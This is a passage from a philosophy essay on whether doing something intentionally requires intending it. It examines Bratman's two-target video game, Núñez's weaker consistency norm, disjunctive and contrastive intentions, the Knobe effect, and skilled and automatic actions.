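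Kolodny's inequality therefore can't settle the dispute by itself. If trying to hit a target involves intending to hit it, the player can't try for both targets without intending to hit both, and is right to have both intentions whenever the prize is large enough. Otherwise, Bratman's player is better off trying for both without those intentions.

### Núñez's alternative norm

One can reject strong consistency without following Kolodny in rejecting every demand of this kind. Núñez proposes a weaker norm, modeled on a revision philosophers have already made to the rule that people must intend the means to their ends.

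In its simplest form, the rule about means is too strict. John Broome imagines someone who intends to fly to Venice tomorrow and believes that she must wake at six to do so. She knows that the neighbour's donkey brays at six every morning and will wake her, so she doesn't have to intend to wake then. The same is true when the means is something the person does. In an example Broome takes from Frances Kamm, a doctor intends to relieve a patient's pain and knows that the necessary dose of morphine will kill the patient as a side effect. The doctor also intends to admit someone new, which requires a bed that only a death can free. The doctor need not intend to kill anyone to free the bed, because the death will follow from the pain relief. Broome's version of the rule therefore requires people to intend a means only when they believe that it won't come about unless they intend it.

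Núñez makes the same change to the consistency norm. The usual version, which he calls End Consistency, forbids a person to intend two ends when she believes that achieving one would prevent the other. His alternative, End-Intention Consistency, forbids her to intend one end while believing that her *intending* it would prevent another end she intends. Under this norm, intending two results that exclude each other is irrational only if she also believes that intending one would prevent the other.

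The player in the original game doesn't believe this. He knows that hitting target 2 would prevent him from hitting target 1, but he doesn't believe he would hit target 2 if he intended to, because he isn't that good a shot. For all he believes, he could intend to hit target 2 and still hit target 1. He can pursue both and, in Bratman's phrase, quoted by Núñez, "let the world decide". The alternative norm therefore permits him to intend both hits.

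Now suppose that target 1 is easy. The player is confident that if he intended to hit it, he would shoot at it, and that if he shot at it, he would hit it. He also knows that hitting it would prevent him from hitting target 2. So he believes that if he intended to hit target 1, he would not hit target 2. If he still intended to hit each target, he would, given what he believes, be sabotaging one of his pursuits. Núñez finds it plausible that this *would* be irrational, and his norm forbids it.

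The norm doesn't always apply to a player who never misses, as the hidden-target case shows. He can still intend to hit the target behind the left screen and intend to hit it behind the right one. If the target is behind the left screen, his shot to the right fails because nothing is there, and his intention to hit the target on the left didn't cause that failure.

The norm depends on whether the person believes that one intention would defeat another, so it is less sensitive to probabilities than Kolodny's inequality. It doesn't apply if the second intention merely reduces the chance of carrying out the first, as when two good shots can shut the machines down. A player with a 95 per cent chance of hitting target 1 may or may not count as believing that he would hit it, and whether the norm permits his two intentions depends on the answer. Kolodny's calculation has no such cut-off, because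 the prize needed to justify both intentions keeps growing as the player approaches certainty.

Núñez says that his norm and End Consistency could both be genuine requirements of rationality, or only one of them could be, or neither. He claims that anyone who accepts End Consistency should also accept his norm, but that someone persuaded by the video-game example can accept his norm and reject End Consistency. He adds that even philosophers who deny that rationality requires any formal coherence could accept his norm, since nobody has described a case in which a person has most reason to violate it.

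The comparison with means makes sense of the weaker norm, but it doesn't show that the stronger one is false. The traveller who relies on the donkey to wake her can still do everything she intends, which is to wake up, catch her flight and arrive in Venice. Bratman's objection is that the player with two intentions knows he can't do everything he intends, however well the evening goes.

### What remains of Bratman's argument

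If End-Intention Consistency is the only consistency norm that applies to the player, Bratman's argument fails. He needs it to be irrational for the player to intend to hit each target, and this weaker norm doesn't support that as long as the targets are hard to hit. A defender of the Simple View can then say that the player is rational, has both intentions and hits target 1 intentionally.

Bratman's argument needs a case in which it is reasonable to try for each result but unreasonable to intend each. Making the targets easy would not provide one. The weaker norm would then forbid the two intentions, but it would no longer be sensible for the player to try for both. If he is sure to hit target 1 whenever he tries, a shot at target 2 adds nothing to his chance of the reward.

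One could imagine a stranger machine that disables the gun aimed at target 1 as soon as the player intends to hit target 2, but does nothing if he merely tries to hit it. If the player knows this, the weaker norm forbids him to have both intentions, but it still makes sense for him to try for both targets. The example works only if there is a difference between intending and merely trying for the machine to detect, and Adams would deny that there is. So Bratman can restore his argument under the weaker norm only if he first establishes that people can try to do things they don't intend to do.

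Bratman's other evidence is that people try to revise conflicting intentions, while the player feels no pressure to revise anything. This evidence also becomes weaker. If people mostly feel this pressure when one intention threatens to defeat another, we should expect the player to feel none even if he has both intentions.

The weaker norm, however, is probably not the only one. Bratman's absent-minded cyclist intends to stop at the bookstore but doubts that he will remember. Suppose that he intends to be there at six, also intends to be at a swimming pool across town at six, and knows he can't do both. He is so forgetful that he doesn't believe either intention would lead him to act. He therefore doesn't believe that intending to go to the pool would keep him from the bookstore, so End-Intention Consistency permits him to intend both. But surely he has still made a mistake in double-booking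 himself, and his poor memory doesn't excuse it. The case suggests that plans for the future are subject to a stricter standard. It isn't an objection to Núñez, who never claims that his norm is sufficient.

Bratman can explain what is wrong with the cyclist's plans. The cyclist needs to know where he will be at six so that he can decide when to leave work and whom to meet, and he can't work that out from two incompatible intentions. The player has no comparable need. Even if he planned the evening that morning, as Bratman's reply about proximal intentions supposes, his other plans depend on his being at the arcade playing two games, not on which target he hits. The best justification for strong consistency is that it helps with coordination, and that justification is weakest in the video-game case, where Bratman most needs it.

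Bratman could still insist that all intentions must be consistent because consistency is part of what makes them intentions, and deny that the player has any about the individual targets. That position is coherent, and rejecting it requires giving up the principle that a person can always combine two rational intentions. But it should no longer persuade someone who started out thinking that the player intends to hit each target. If the player hits target 1 intentionally, the Simple View and an exceptionless demand for strong consistency can't both be true. Which of them to give up depends mainly on whether the player's two attempts already involve two intentions.

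## Whether the player hits that particular target intentionally

A defender of the Simple View can avoid the dispute over consistency by denying that the player hits target 1 intentionally. On this reply, he intentionally hits one of the two targets. The Simple View then requires only that he intend to hit one of the two, and he can carry out that intention even though he can't hit both. The intention is disjunctive, in that he intends to hit target 1 or target 2 without intending to hit either one in particular. Bratman considers and rejects this reply.

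Both sides agree that the player's act is intentional under some description. On Davidson's account, hitting target 1 and hitting one of the two targets are the same act, so the dispute is over whether the act is intentional under both descriptions or only under the vaguer one. Because Hamlet doesn't know that Polonius is the man behind the arras, he does not kill Polonius intentionally. The player, by contrast, knows which target is which and watches his missile reach target 1.

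The defender must also show that hitting one of the two targets is *all* the player does intentionally. Bratman can agree that the player does this intentionally, since anyone who intentionally hits target 1 while wanting to hit at least one target has presumably also intentionally hit one of the two.

### Three games in which the reply seems right

Bratman accepts that the reply fits some games similar to his. Suppose you face a single target that you know is either target 1 or target 2. The label is on the back, and you get the reward whichever it is. You shoot and hit it, and it turns out to be target 1. In a natural sense of "trying", you were trying to hit whatever was in front of you, not target 1 in particular. You also didn't knowingly hit target 1. Bratman finds it plausible that you intentionally hit one of the two targets but did not intentionally hit target 1.

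As with Hamlet, whether you hit the target intentionally depends on how it is labelled. You intentionally hit *that* target, the one you were looking at. Even if the player of the linked games had never learned his targets' numbers, he would still know them as the left one and the right one, and Bratman could restate his whole argument in those terms.

Now suppose two targets are close together and you have one gun. You are only skilled enough to aim somewhere near the pair, so you fire in their direction, trying to hit one or the other, and you hit target 1. You can see which target is which, but nothing you did was directed at target 1 in particular, and with the same aim you might just as well have hit target 2. Again, it seems that you intentionally hit one of them without intentionally hitting target 1.

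The editors of the *Philosophical Review* suggested another variation to Bratman, in which the player knows that the machine will tell him only that he has hit a target, not which one. Bratman is more cautious about this case, saying that it "may be plausible" to insist that all the player does intentionally is hit one of the targets.

The table compares these games with Bratman's own. It assumes that in the last variation the player still steers each missile by sight but can't see where it lands.

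| Game | Does the player aim at target 1 in particular? | Does the sight of target 1 alone guide the shot that hits it? | Does he learn that he has hit target 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target with a hidden label | Only as "the target in front of me" | Yes | Not when he shoots |
| One gun and two close targets | No | No | He may |
| A machine that reports only "a hit" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bratman's linked games | Yes | Yes | Yes |

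On this assumption, Bratman seems to concede too much about the uninformative machine. A player with a single game might steer well and hit the target but never find out, because the screen goes dark just before impact. He surely hit it intentionally, just as Davidson's copier can intentionally make ten copies without knowing that he has. If we add a second game and a bell that rings when either missile hits, the player doesn't know which target he hit. But he aimed at target 1 just as before, and it is hard to see why the bell would make his hit unintentional. Bratman himself says that trying unsuccessfully to hit target 2 does not make the hit on target 1 any less intentional. He could withdraw his concession about the bell without harming his argument.

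### What is special about the linked games

Bratman gives four reasons for saying that the player of the linked games intentionally hits target 1:

1. He wants to hit target 1, and so he is trying to hit it.
2. His perception of target 1, and not of any other target, guides this attempt.
3. He hits target 1 in the way he was trying to, and his success depends on his skill.
4. He stops trying to hit target 1 because he sees that he has hit that very target, and not merely that he has hit some target.

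When all this is true, Bratman thinks it is "too weak" to say only that the player has intentionally hit one of the targets.

Guidance is the biggest difference between the linked games and the game with one gun. Suppose target 1 drifts to the left. In the linked games, the player's left hand follows it while his right hand keeps steering towards target 2. With one gun, he would at most shift his aim a little to keep the two targets roughly in the middle. The games also differ in skill, since the player's skill with his left hand is a skill at hitting target 1, while the marksman with one gun has only the skill to hit something in the area.

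The first reason is easier to challenge. The player wants to hit target 1 only because it would win him the reward, and hitting target 2 would do just as well. But people do most things as a means to something else, and they still do them intentionally. A commuter who would have been equally happy with the bus still takes the train intentionally.

Bratman sees a difficulty with the fourth reason. The player knows that he can't hit both targets, so he would also have stopped trying to hit target 1 if he had hit target 2 instead. People usually stop when they have achieved what they set out to do, so a defender of the Simple View could argue that the player's aim is just to hit one of the two targets. Bratman answers that the player *actually* stops trying to hit target 1 because he sees that he has hit it.

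A further answer doesn't depend on how the attempt ended. Someone looking for her keys stops feeling in her coat pocket as soon as she finds them in her bag. It doesn't follow that she wasn't searching the pocket intentionally. Her stopping shows that she was searching it to find the keys. In the same way, the player's readiness to stop after hitting either target shows why he was aiming at target 1. It doesn't show that his hitting target 1 wasn't intentional.

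### The disjunctive reading

A coin toss illustrates the case for the disjunctive reading. Suppose you win a bet if a coin lands flat on the table, whichever way up, and lose if it rolls onto the floor. You toss it carefully and it lands heads. You intentionally got the coin to land heads or tails on the table, but you did not intentionally get heads, even though you won by getting heads and watched it happen. So a person can carry out a disjunctive intention in one particular way without intentionally doing it in that way.

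The comparison is flawed because you had no control over whether the coin came up heads. In this respect the toss is like firing one gun at two close targets. To support the Simple View, we need a case where a person controls each result separately and still brings about only the disjunction intentionally.

Suppose a woman is shut in a room with two stiff doors, each with a key in its lock. She knows that opening either door will bolt the other. She works both keys at once, and after a minute the left lock gives way. If someone asks whether she meant to open the left door, she may well answer that she meant to open one of them and didn't care which. This natural answer supports the disjunctive reading. But if someone asks whether she opened the left door by accident, she will say of course not, because she had been working at it for a minute.

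The two answers are compatible because the questions suggest different contrasts. She intentionally opened the left door *rather than leaving it shut*, but not *rather than opening the right one*, since nothing she did favoured the left. Likewise, the player intentionally hits target 1 rather than missing it, but not rather than hitting target 2. Much of the appeal of the disjunctive reading probably comes from hearing Bratman's premise as a claim about hitting target 1 rather than target 2.

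A defender might try to use the same distinction to save the Simple View. If the player intentionally hits target 1 rather than missing it, perhaps he intends to hit target 1 rather than miss it. But by symmetry he would also intend to hit target 2 rather than miss it, and he knows that he can't do both, so the inconsistency returns. To avoid it, the defender has to deny that the player hits target 1 intentionally, even on the more favourable reading of that claim.

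### Whether trying has to be consistent too

A defender of the disjunctive reading could also challenge Bratman's claim that the player is trying to hit each target. Bratman relies on strong consistency to conclude that his sensible player does not intend either hit. Perhaps trying is subject to the same demand. If so, the same reasoning implies that a sensible player does not try to hit target 1 and does not try to hit target 2, but tries only to hit one or the other.

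If the player didn't try to hit target 1 in particular, Bratman would lose most of his reasons for calling the hit intentional, because they describe an attempt on target 1 that the sight of the target guides and the hit ends. Bratman could reply that people can sensibly try for two incompatible results, but a defender of the Simple View can then ask why they can't sensibly intend both. Either trying and intending both have to be consistent, and the player doesn't hit target 1 intentionally, or neither has to be, and he can intend to hit each target. Both outcomes would save the Simple View, so Bratman needs intending, but not trying, to require consistency.

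Suppose a student applies to two colleges that she knows share their lists of candidates and never admit the same person. She writes a separate essay for each college, visits both, and asks a different teacher to recommend her to each. There is nothing irrational about this, and nobody would advise her to withdraw an application because they can't both succeed. If trying to get into each college violates a demand for consistency, a sensible person can ignore that demand.

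Intending is different, at least for plans about the future. The student would be making a mistake if she intended to attend both colleges and therefore signed a lease in each town. She can sensibly intend to attend whichever college admits her. Ferrero (2016), in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, begins by observing that people are hardly ever certain about all the relevant circumstances when they plan. A disjunctive intention helps with this uncertainty because it lets the student plan the part of next year that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as saving for the fees, while she keeps working on both applications.

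Someone who thinks that attempts have to be consistent can reply that we have misdescribed the student. She is trying to get into one college or the other, rather than trying to get into each, and the two applications are her means of doing so. On this description her efforts are consistent, and the example doesn't show that sensible people try for incompatible results.

But this description leaves out failed attempts. If the first college turns her down and the second admits her, one of her attempts has failed. If she had only been trying to get into one or the other, nothing she was trying to do would have failed. Similarly, when the player's right-hand missile goes wide, he *misses* target 2. The missile also fails to hit the clock on the arcade wall, but he doesn't miss the clock, because he wasn't aiming at it. This difference is hard to explain unless he was trying to hit target 2.

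The disjunctive description, that the player is trying to hit one of the two targets, also explains too little of what he does. When the left-hand missile drifts, he moves his left hand to bring it back. The description does not explain why he moves that hand in that direction. We have to add that he is using his left hand to hit target 1, which seems to be just what people mean when they say he is trying to hit target 1.

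So the appeal to consistency does not show that the player isn't trying to hit each target. Bratman still has to explain why intentions must be consistent when attempts needn't be, and the need to plan explains this less well for the player than for the student with her two leases. A defender of the Simple View who grants that the player is trying to hit each target would do better to raise this objection than to deny that he hits target 1 intentionally.

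### Whether separate guidance shows a separate aim

Defenders of the disjunctive reading can also accept that the player guides each missile separately but say that this is only how he carries out a single aim.

Suppose the player has two self-guiding missiles, each locked onto its own target. He presses one button to launch both, and the missile aimed at target 1 hits. A device inside that missile tracks only target 1 all the way to the end. It would be odd to infer from how the device works that the player has a separate aim for each target. He may not even know how the missiles find their way. Similarly, once a practised player has decided to go for the reward, each of his hands may follow its target with little thought. The separate guidance would then be evidence of his training rather than of his aims.

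This objection has some force against anyone who thinks that separate guidance is enough by itself. But Bratman's player also sees both targets, knows which hand is steering towards which, and can intervene in either attempt. If target 2 starts moving too fast, he can give up on it and concentrate on target 1. He can't intervene like this with a missile that is already guiding itself. He may make many small corrections with his left hand without thinking about them, but he knows what they are for. If asked what he is doing with that hand, he will say that he is trying to hit target 1.

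Di Nucci (2008) argues in *Mind Out of Action* that an action is intentional if and only if it is under the agent's guidance, though someone could still deny that guidance is enough, however fully the player takes part in it. He developed the view to explain automatic actions, such as brushing one's teeth or ducking a blow, which he thinks are intentional even if no particular state of mind causes them. If he is right and the player guides the missile all the way to target 1, the hit is intentional, whatever the player intends.

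Harry Frankfurt, whose account of guidance Di Nucci adapts, drew a weaker conclusion. According to Di Nucci, Frankfurt thought that guidance makes a movement an action but not necessarily an intentional one, because he equated acting intentionally with acting with an intention. A defender of the disjunctive reading could likewise say that the player hits target 1 under his own guidance, but that all he does intentionally is hit one of the two targets. This position is consistent, but it puts hitting target 1 in the same class as alerting the prowler in Davidson's example, which is the agent's own act but is not intentional under that description. The two cases differ because the player aimed at target 1, whereas the man who turned on the light had no idea that there was a prowler.

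Resting Bratman's premise on the guidance view would be unfair to defenders of the Simple View. The guidance view counts actions as intentional without requiring an intention to perform them, so anyone who accepts it has already given up the Simple View. The case for the premise is better if it relies on features that both sides recognise, such as that the player aims at target 1 and knows that he does.

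A more sophisticated defence of the disjunctive reading could draw on Garcia's view that to do something intentionally is to do it in the way one intended. Garcia adds that people normally intend their intention to produce the action by some path, which they usually have only dimly in mind. The player could have a disjunctive intention with two such paths, steering the left missile into target 1 or steering the right missile into target 2. Guiding each missile separately would then be part of how he intended to hit one of the targets, and we wouldn't need a separate intention for each target to explain it.

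This explains how one intention could lead to two separately guided attempts, but it doesn't show that the hit on target 1 is not intentional. A path to a goal consists largely of things people do on purpose, and the path that worked here consisted entirely of steering a missile into target 1. Garcia also allows that some actions are intentional to a greater or lesser extent, which he finds useful for certain deviant causal chains. The player's hit on target 1 doesn't seem to be intentional only to a lesser extent, since the missile went where he was steering it by the route he had in mind, without any deviance.

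Di Nucci argues in *Simply, false* that Garcia's and Rowland Stout's objections to the video-game case both fail. In any case, the disjunctive reading gives no good reason to deny that the player hits target 1 intentionally. It is more convincing as an account of what he *intends*. He may well have a single intention to hit one target or the other, which would explain why he plays both games and is satisfied with either result. Bratman can accept this. If that is the player's only intention about the targets, and he hits target 1 intentionally, then he has intentionally done something he did not intend to do.

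## Side effects, skilled movements and routine acts as further counterexamples

The Simple View covers every intentional action, so it could be false even if the player does intend to hit each target. Bratman thought the video game showed only a small difference between what people intend and what they do intentionally, and he used other cases to show a larger one. These cases don't involve incompatible aims, so a defender of the Simple View can't answer them by rejecting strong consistency.

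### The runner's sneakers

A man intends to run a marathon and believes that running it will wear down his sneakers. Bratman says it doesn't follow that he intends to wear them down, and normally he won't. He does intend to get to the track by nine. He works out how to get there in time, and his beliefs about where the track is guide him when he sets off. He doesn't look for ways of wearing down his sneakers, or monitor their condition to decide how to run. He has no wish for worn sneakers as an end in itself, but that alone doesn't explain the difference, because he doesn't want to be at the track by nine as an end in itself either.

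Now suppose the sneakers are a family heirloom, and he consciously notices during the race that he is wearing them down. Bratman thinks we would then say he wears them down intentionally. But he still isn't looking for ways to do it, so he seems to have no new intention. If so, he does something intentionally that he doesn't intend to do.

Bratman explains this by the different purposes served by calling an action intentional and saying that someone intends something. We call actions intentional partly to identify what people must answer for. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick went further and counted all foreseen consequences as intended, because "we cannot evade responsibility for any foreseen bad consequences" by pleading that we didn't desire them. Bratman accepts that responsibility affects which actions we call intentional, but he thinks it shouldn't affect what we say people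 intend, because we use intentions to explain and predict behaviour. If the runner intended to wear down his sneakers, we would expect him to scuff his feet when the soles were holding up too well. He won't do that, so saying he has this intention would make our predictions of his behaviour worse.

This is a good reason not to follow Sidgwick, but it is less convincing as a refutation of the Simple View, because a defender can agree that the runner doesn't intend to wear down his sneakers and deny that he does so intentionally. He does it knowingly, which may be enough to make him responsible. If his sister asks whether he ruined their grandfather's shoes on purpose, he can truthfully say no, though he knew it would happen. The video-game player couldn't truthfully say that he didn't hit target 1 on purpose. Whether "intentionally" covers everything a person does knowingly, or only what he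 does on purpose, depends partly on what the word means.

### Surveys about side effects

Joshua Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park whether a company chairman had brought about a side effect intentionally. In one version of the story, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. Of the people who read this version, 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. In the other version, the programme *helps* the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent, but only 23 per cent of those who read it said that he helped the environment intentionally.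 Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the comparison with nearly 8,000 people and found the same asymmetry, which philosophers call the Knobe effect.

Knobe later asked about intending as well. Peet reports in *Contrastive Intentions* that in cases where people readily say that someone brought about a foreseen side effect intentionally, most avoid saying that he intended it. Taken at face value, their answers contradict the Simple View. Hugh McCann responded with two further studies in *Intentional action and intending* (2005). He argued that the Simple View best explains all the results, including his own, which at first seemed to agree with the earlier ones.

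A defender of the Simple View could appeal to the wording of such questions. "Was it his intention to harm the environment?" sounds like a question about the chairman's purpose, so someone might answer no because he was after profits, without having any view about whether he also intended the harm. But the wording can't be the whole explanation if people also deny that he *intended* the harm, since that question is less obviously about his purpose.

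The asymmetry between harm and help raises a different problem for using the surveys against the Simple View. The two chairmen foresee their side effects equally clearly and care about them equally little. If acting intentionally depends only on how an action is related to the agent's state of mind, they should get the same verdict. Since most people judge them differently, either most people are wrong about one of them, or whether an action is intentional depends partly on whether it is good or bad.

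Bratman's proposal leads naturally to the second conclusion. If responsibility affects what counts as intentional, people should treat a harmful side effect differently from a helpful one. The chairman's intentions don't differ in the same way, so the Simple View would be false. A defender of the Simple View can reply that people use "intentionally" to blame the first chairman, who plainly deserves it, even though he harmed the environment knowingly but not intentionally. We can't use the percentages to choose between these explanations, because both predict them. The surveys are therefore much better evidence about how people use the word than about whether intentional action requires a matching intention.

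### Peet's contrastive intentions

Peet tries to keep the Simple View while respecting the majority's answers to both questions. In his main example, a billionaire offers Ben money to fill a house with poisonous gas. Ben starts pumping and then discovers that a family is inside. He doesn't want to kill them, but he won't get the money if he stops, so he continues and they die. It seems true that Ben intentionally killed the family and false that he intended to kill them. Like the runner, he wasn't looking for ways to bring about the side effect, and he wouldn't have tried to stop the family if they had escaped.

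One argument that Ben did intend to kill the family doesn't assume the Simple View. He seriously considered the fact that they would die if he kept pumping, and decided to keep pumping anyway. An honest person in his position would admit to choosing the whole outcome, including the deaths. So he decided to kill them, and a rational person who decides to do something intends to do it.

Bratman has accepted that people decide on whole outcomes. According to Peet, Bratman's later view is that an agent's policies, such as one against killing innocent people, can keep part of the chosen outcome out of what the agent intends. Peet replies that policies have exceptions, and this case may be one. He also doubts that someone who knowingly chooses to violate their own policy can avoid the charge of inconsistency by not intending the violation.

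Peet's own solution is to treat intending as a relation between a person, an action and an alternative. Ben intends to kill the family *rather than stop pumping*, but he doesn't intend to kill them *rather than let them live*. Preferences are similar, since it makes little sense to prefer tea without preferring it to something else. Peet also borrows a comparison from Jonathan Schaffer. You may be able to tell that the man on television is George Bush rather than Janet Jackson, but not that he is George Bush rather than Will Ferrell, who used to impersonate him. You have only partly answered the question of who he is, just as Ben has only partly settled whether to kill the family.

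An ordinary intention to do A, which Peet calls "all-out", is an intention to do A rather than not do it. Ben has an all-out intention to keep pumping but only a contrastive intention to kill. Peet's version of the Simple View says that a person does A intentionally only if, for some alternative B, he intends to do A rather than B. Ben meets this condition, and so does the runner if he intends to wear down his sneakers rather than drop out of the race.

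Peet uses the same idea to answer the video-game argument. The player intends to hit target 1 rather than hit neither target, and he intends to hit target 2 rather than hit neither. Unlike intentions to hit each target rather than *miss* it, these two don't conflict, because neither commits him to favouring one target over the other.

It doesn't follow, Peet argues, that the player intends to hit both targets rather than neither, because such intentions don't always combine. Suppose I go out in a good suit with an umbrella and an ugly coat. I intend to use the umbrella rather than get wet, and to wear the coat rather than get wet. But I don't intend to do both rather than get wet, because I will put on the coat only if the wind makes the umbrella useless. Once one of these measures works, my intention to take the other lapses. Likewise, once the player hits target 1, his intention about target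 2 lapses.

This avoids the inconsistency, but it makes the player's attitude to target 1 too much like Ben's attitude to the family's deaths. The player is trying to hit target 1, but Ben isn't trying to kill anyone. Peet says that merely contrastive intentions don't always lead people to pursue what they intend, which allows for both cases but doesn't explain the difference between them. We need something else to explain why the player's intention guides his left hand while Ben's intention doesn't guide his actions towards the deaths. Once we have that explanation, it isn't clear what the contrastive intention adds.

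Peet does give Ben's intention a role. Most people would find it very hard to go on pumping, so Ben has to overcome his scruples, perhaps by looking away or thinking about the money. Peet argues that he doesn't have to do this just because he believes the family will die. Even if Ben expected them to smell the gas and escape, he might resolve to continue if they didn't, and he would have to prepare himself for that. But an intention to *keep pumping even if they stay*, which isn't an intention to kill, seems to explain this equally well, since it requires the same nerve.

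One might doubt that these attitudes are intentions, because they don't always lead to action and don't exclude incompatible aims as Bratman takes intentions to. Peet says that little of substance depends on the label. He concedes that if "intention" is reserved for the all-out kind, the Simple View is strictly false, though close enough to the truth to explain its appeal. Bratman could accept that concession, because his argument was about whether the player intends "flat out" to hit each target, and Peet agrees that a rational player doesn't.

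Peet also considers a case from Ben Bronner and Simon Goldstein, in which Millie posts a bomb to the Smiths' house, intending to kill either Mr or Ms Smith. Mr Smith opens it and dies. Millie seems to have killed him intentionally, but she did not intend to kill him in particular. On Peet's view, she intended to kill him rather than neither of them, which is enough to satisfy the Simple View.

Millie's case resembles the game in which a marksman fires one gun at two close targets. She sent one bomb to one address and did nothing to direct it at Mr Smith rather than Ms Smith. If Bratman was right about the marksman, it seems we should also say that Millie intentionally killed one of the Smiths without intentionally killing Mr Smith. Most of us resist saying so, probably because it sounds like an excuse for murder. As with the chairman, our verdict may depend on what she is responsible for.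 The marksman's case raises no such worry, and the Simple View gives a plausible result there without appealing to contrastive intentions.

### A jump shot and an unexpected catch

Parts of skilled movements are a clearer test than side effects, because blame has little to do with them. Bratman imagines a basketball player who intends to shoot a jump shot and knows that this will involve stopping on his left foot. Stopping is part of making the shot, not a side effect. But a skilled player's plans don't usually include such detail. He may intend only to shoot, perhaps as part of a larger plan to score and then steal the next pass. Bratman thinks that if the player stops on his left foot while carrying out this plan, he may well do so intentionally without having intended to.

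If this is right, a person can rationally intend to do something, know that it requires a particular movement, and yet not intend that movement. Bratman says the movement is part of the intention's motivational potential, which covers what the person could do intentionally in carrying it out.

As with the sneakers, he thinks the verdict is clearest when the player consciously notes the stop as he shoots and it matters to him independently, say because he has recently injured that foot. But these additions also help the Simple View. A player who is nursing an injury and notices which foot he is stopping on may well adjust his landing to protect it, and it is then natural to say that he intends to stop on that foot, and to do it gently. If he never thinks about the foot, it is easier to deny that he intends to stop on it, but also easier to deny that he does so intentionally, since stopping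 on his left foot is just how his body carries out the shot he intentionally takes.

Bratman's test for the sneakers doesn't settle whether the basketball player intends to stop on his left foot. The runner lacks an intention to wear down his sneakers partly because he isn't disposed to work out how to do it. The player doesn't work out how to stop on his left foot either, but he may not need to work out how to shoot, and Bratman agrees that he intends to shoot. Skill removes the need for such reasoning whether or not there is an intention. Unlike the runner, the player also controls the movement, and will adjust his foot if the floor is slippery.

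Contrastive intentions do not help much here. Ben chose between killing the family and giving up the money, but a player who has shot thousands of jump shots may never have considered any alternative to stopping on his left foot. Our only reason to credit him with an intention to stop on it rather than miss the shot would be that the theory requires one. The jump shot therefore bears directly on the Simple View, though it is a weaker objection than the video game. A defender can claim that an intention to perform a familiar movement includes an intention to perform its known parts, but must then attribute to the player a great many intentions that he would never mention if asked about his plans.

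Bratman's other sporting example might refute both the Simple View and his own view. You throw me a ball without warning, and I reach up and catch it. I catch it intentionally, unlike someone who merely blinks as it approaches, but perhaps I don't intend anything. If so, Bratman is wrong that people who act intentionally always intend something. He considers whether a general intention to protect oneself from flying objects might be enough, but leaves the question open. If no intention is involved, he says, he would have to limit his view to the central cases of intentional action.

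A general intention of this kind might save Bratman's view, but it wouldn't save the Simple View, which requires an intention to catch the ball. Its defenders can reply that such an intention may begin and end with the catch. The catcher's hand follows the ball, and he would adjust if it swerved. McCann, who thinks a settled objective is enough for intending, could probably call this an intention, if something so brief can count as settled. Bratman is doubtful because he starts with plans for the future, which have little in common with a half-second catch.

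### Changing gear without thinking

Routine actions take up much more of people's lives than surprise catches. Di Nucci (2011), in *Automatic Actions*, gives the examples of turning a door handle, changing down to fourth gear and lighting a cigarette. In a survey that Di Nucci ran for *Mind Out of Action*, people widely agreed that such actions are intentional. A driver changing gear doesn't deliberate about it or pay attention to it. Di Nucci objects to saying that she has an unconscious intention to change gear, on the grounds that philosophers infer such states from the needs of their theories rather than from evidence.

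His book *Mindlessness* describes experiments that show how little some skilled actions depend on thinking. Sian Beilock and her colleagues compared expert golfers with novices. The experts hit the target more often when they had at most three seconds for each putt than when they could take as long as they liked. They also did better when counting recorded tones than when concentrating on their swing. The novices did worse under time pressure and when distracted.

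These results are evidence against the idea that skilled people must attend to each part of what they do, but they don't show that the golfers lack intentions. An expert counting tones still intends to hit the target, and an intention, unlike a train of thought, need not occupy her attention. The experiments may support Bratman's claim that experts form intentions at a higher level than novices do, since attending to the details makes the experts worse. But we can't determine from them whether an expert has an intention about her wrists that she isn't attending to.

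Another experiment in the book is harder to fit with the usual view that people act on what they want. David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave people fresh or week-old popcorn at the cinema. Those who habitually ate popcorn there ate as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh. In a meeting room, or when they had to use their non-dominant hand, they ate more of the fresh. Di Nucci rejects the suggestion that the habitual eaters ate popcorn intentionally but ate stale popcorn unintentionally. Unlike someone who boards the wrong plane, they could taste what they were eating and could have stopped. Their habit looks insensitive to what they would enjoy, but people can intend to do things they don't enjoy, so they may still have intended to eat the popcorn.

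In *The Simple View again*, McCann (2011) restates his two objections to Di Nucci's examples of changing gear and waking a flatmate. He says it is not at all obvious that the examples violate the Simple View. He also says they have no direct bearing on the questions about rationality behind Bratman's argument, because they don't involve people doing what they think they can't do. Di Nucci accepted the second objection but said that McCann had misunderstood the role of the examples.

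Accepting it does little damage to Di Nucci's argument, since a counterexample to the Simple View need not involve consistency. But McCann's first answer is fairly strong. If the gear lever sticks, the driver pushes it again, and if it still won't move, she looks for the cause. If a passenger asks whether she meant to change gear, she will say yes. This is ordinary evidence that she intended to, even though she wasn't thinking about it. An intention to drive, together with a well-trained habit, may produce the same behaviour, but that gives us no reason to prefer Di Nucci's description to McCann's.

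If the noise that wakes the flatmate has some other purpose, however, the example resembles a case in Di Nucci's book. He goes home to collect some documents, knowing that he will interrupt his partner's rehearsal, and he thinks he does so intentionally. A defender of the Simple View can say, as with the sneakers, that Di Nucci interrupts it only knowingly, so the example again depends partly on what "intentionally" means.

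Lumer (2017), in *Automatic Actions*, defends the traditional account, on which most automatic behaviour still counts as intentional because of its connection with intentions. Another of Di Nucci's examples suggests why that connection matters. You are driving your partner to the airport along a road you usually take to work. At the junction you turn towards the office out of habit, although you haven't forgotten where you are going. This turn may be just as automatic as your gear changes, but you wouldn't say you meant to make it. Bratman and McCann can both explain the difference by your intention to drive to the airport, since the gear changes help you get there while the turn takes you the wrong way. McCann can add that you also intend each gear change, while Bratman can leave those details to your skill as a driver.

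## Adams and Mele's causal account of trying

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James describes a patient who has lost all feeling in one arm. A doctor asks him to shut his eyes and raise the arm, but holds it down. When the patient opens his eyes, he is astonished to see that it hasn't moved. Searle used this case to argue for intentions in action, but it is also a puzzle about trying. The patient did something even though his arm stayed still. He tried to raise it, and from the inside he couldn't tell this from raising it.

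The puzzle matters for the video game because Bratman says that the player needs only to *try* to hit each target. If every attempt has an intention behind it, we need to know what the player intends when he tries to hit each target before we can say whether those intentions conflict.

### Whether effortless actions involve trying

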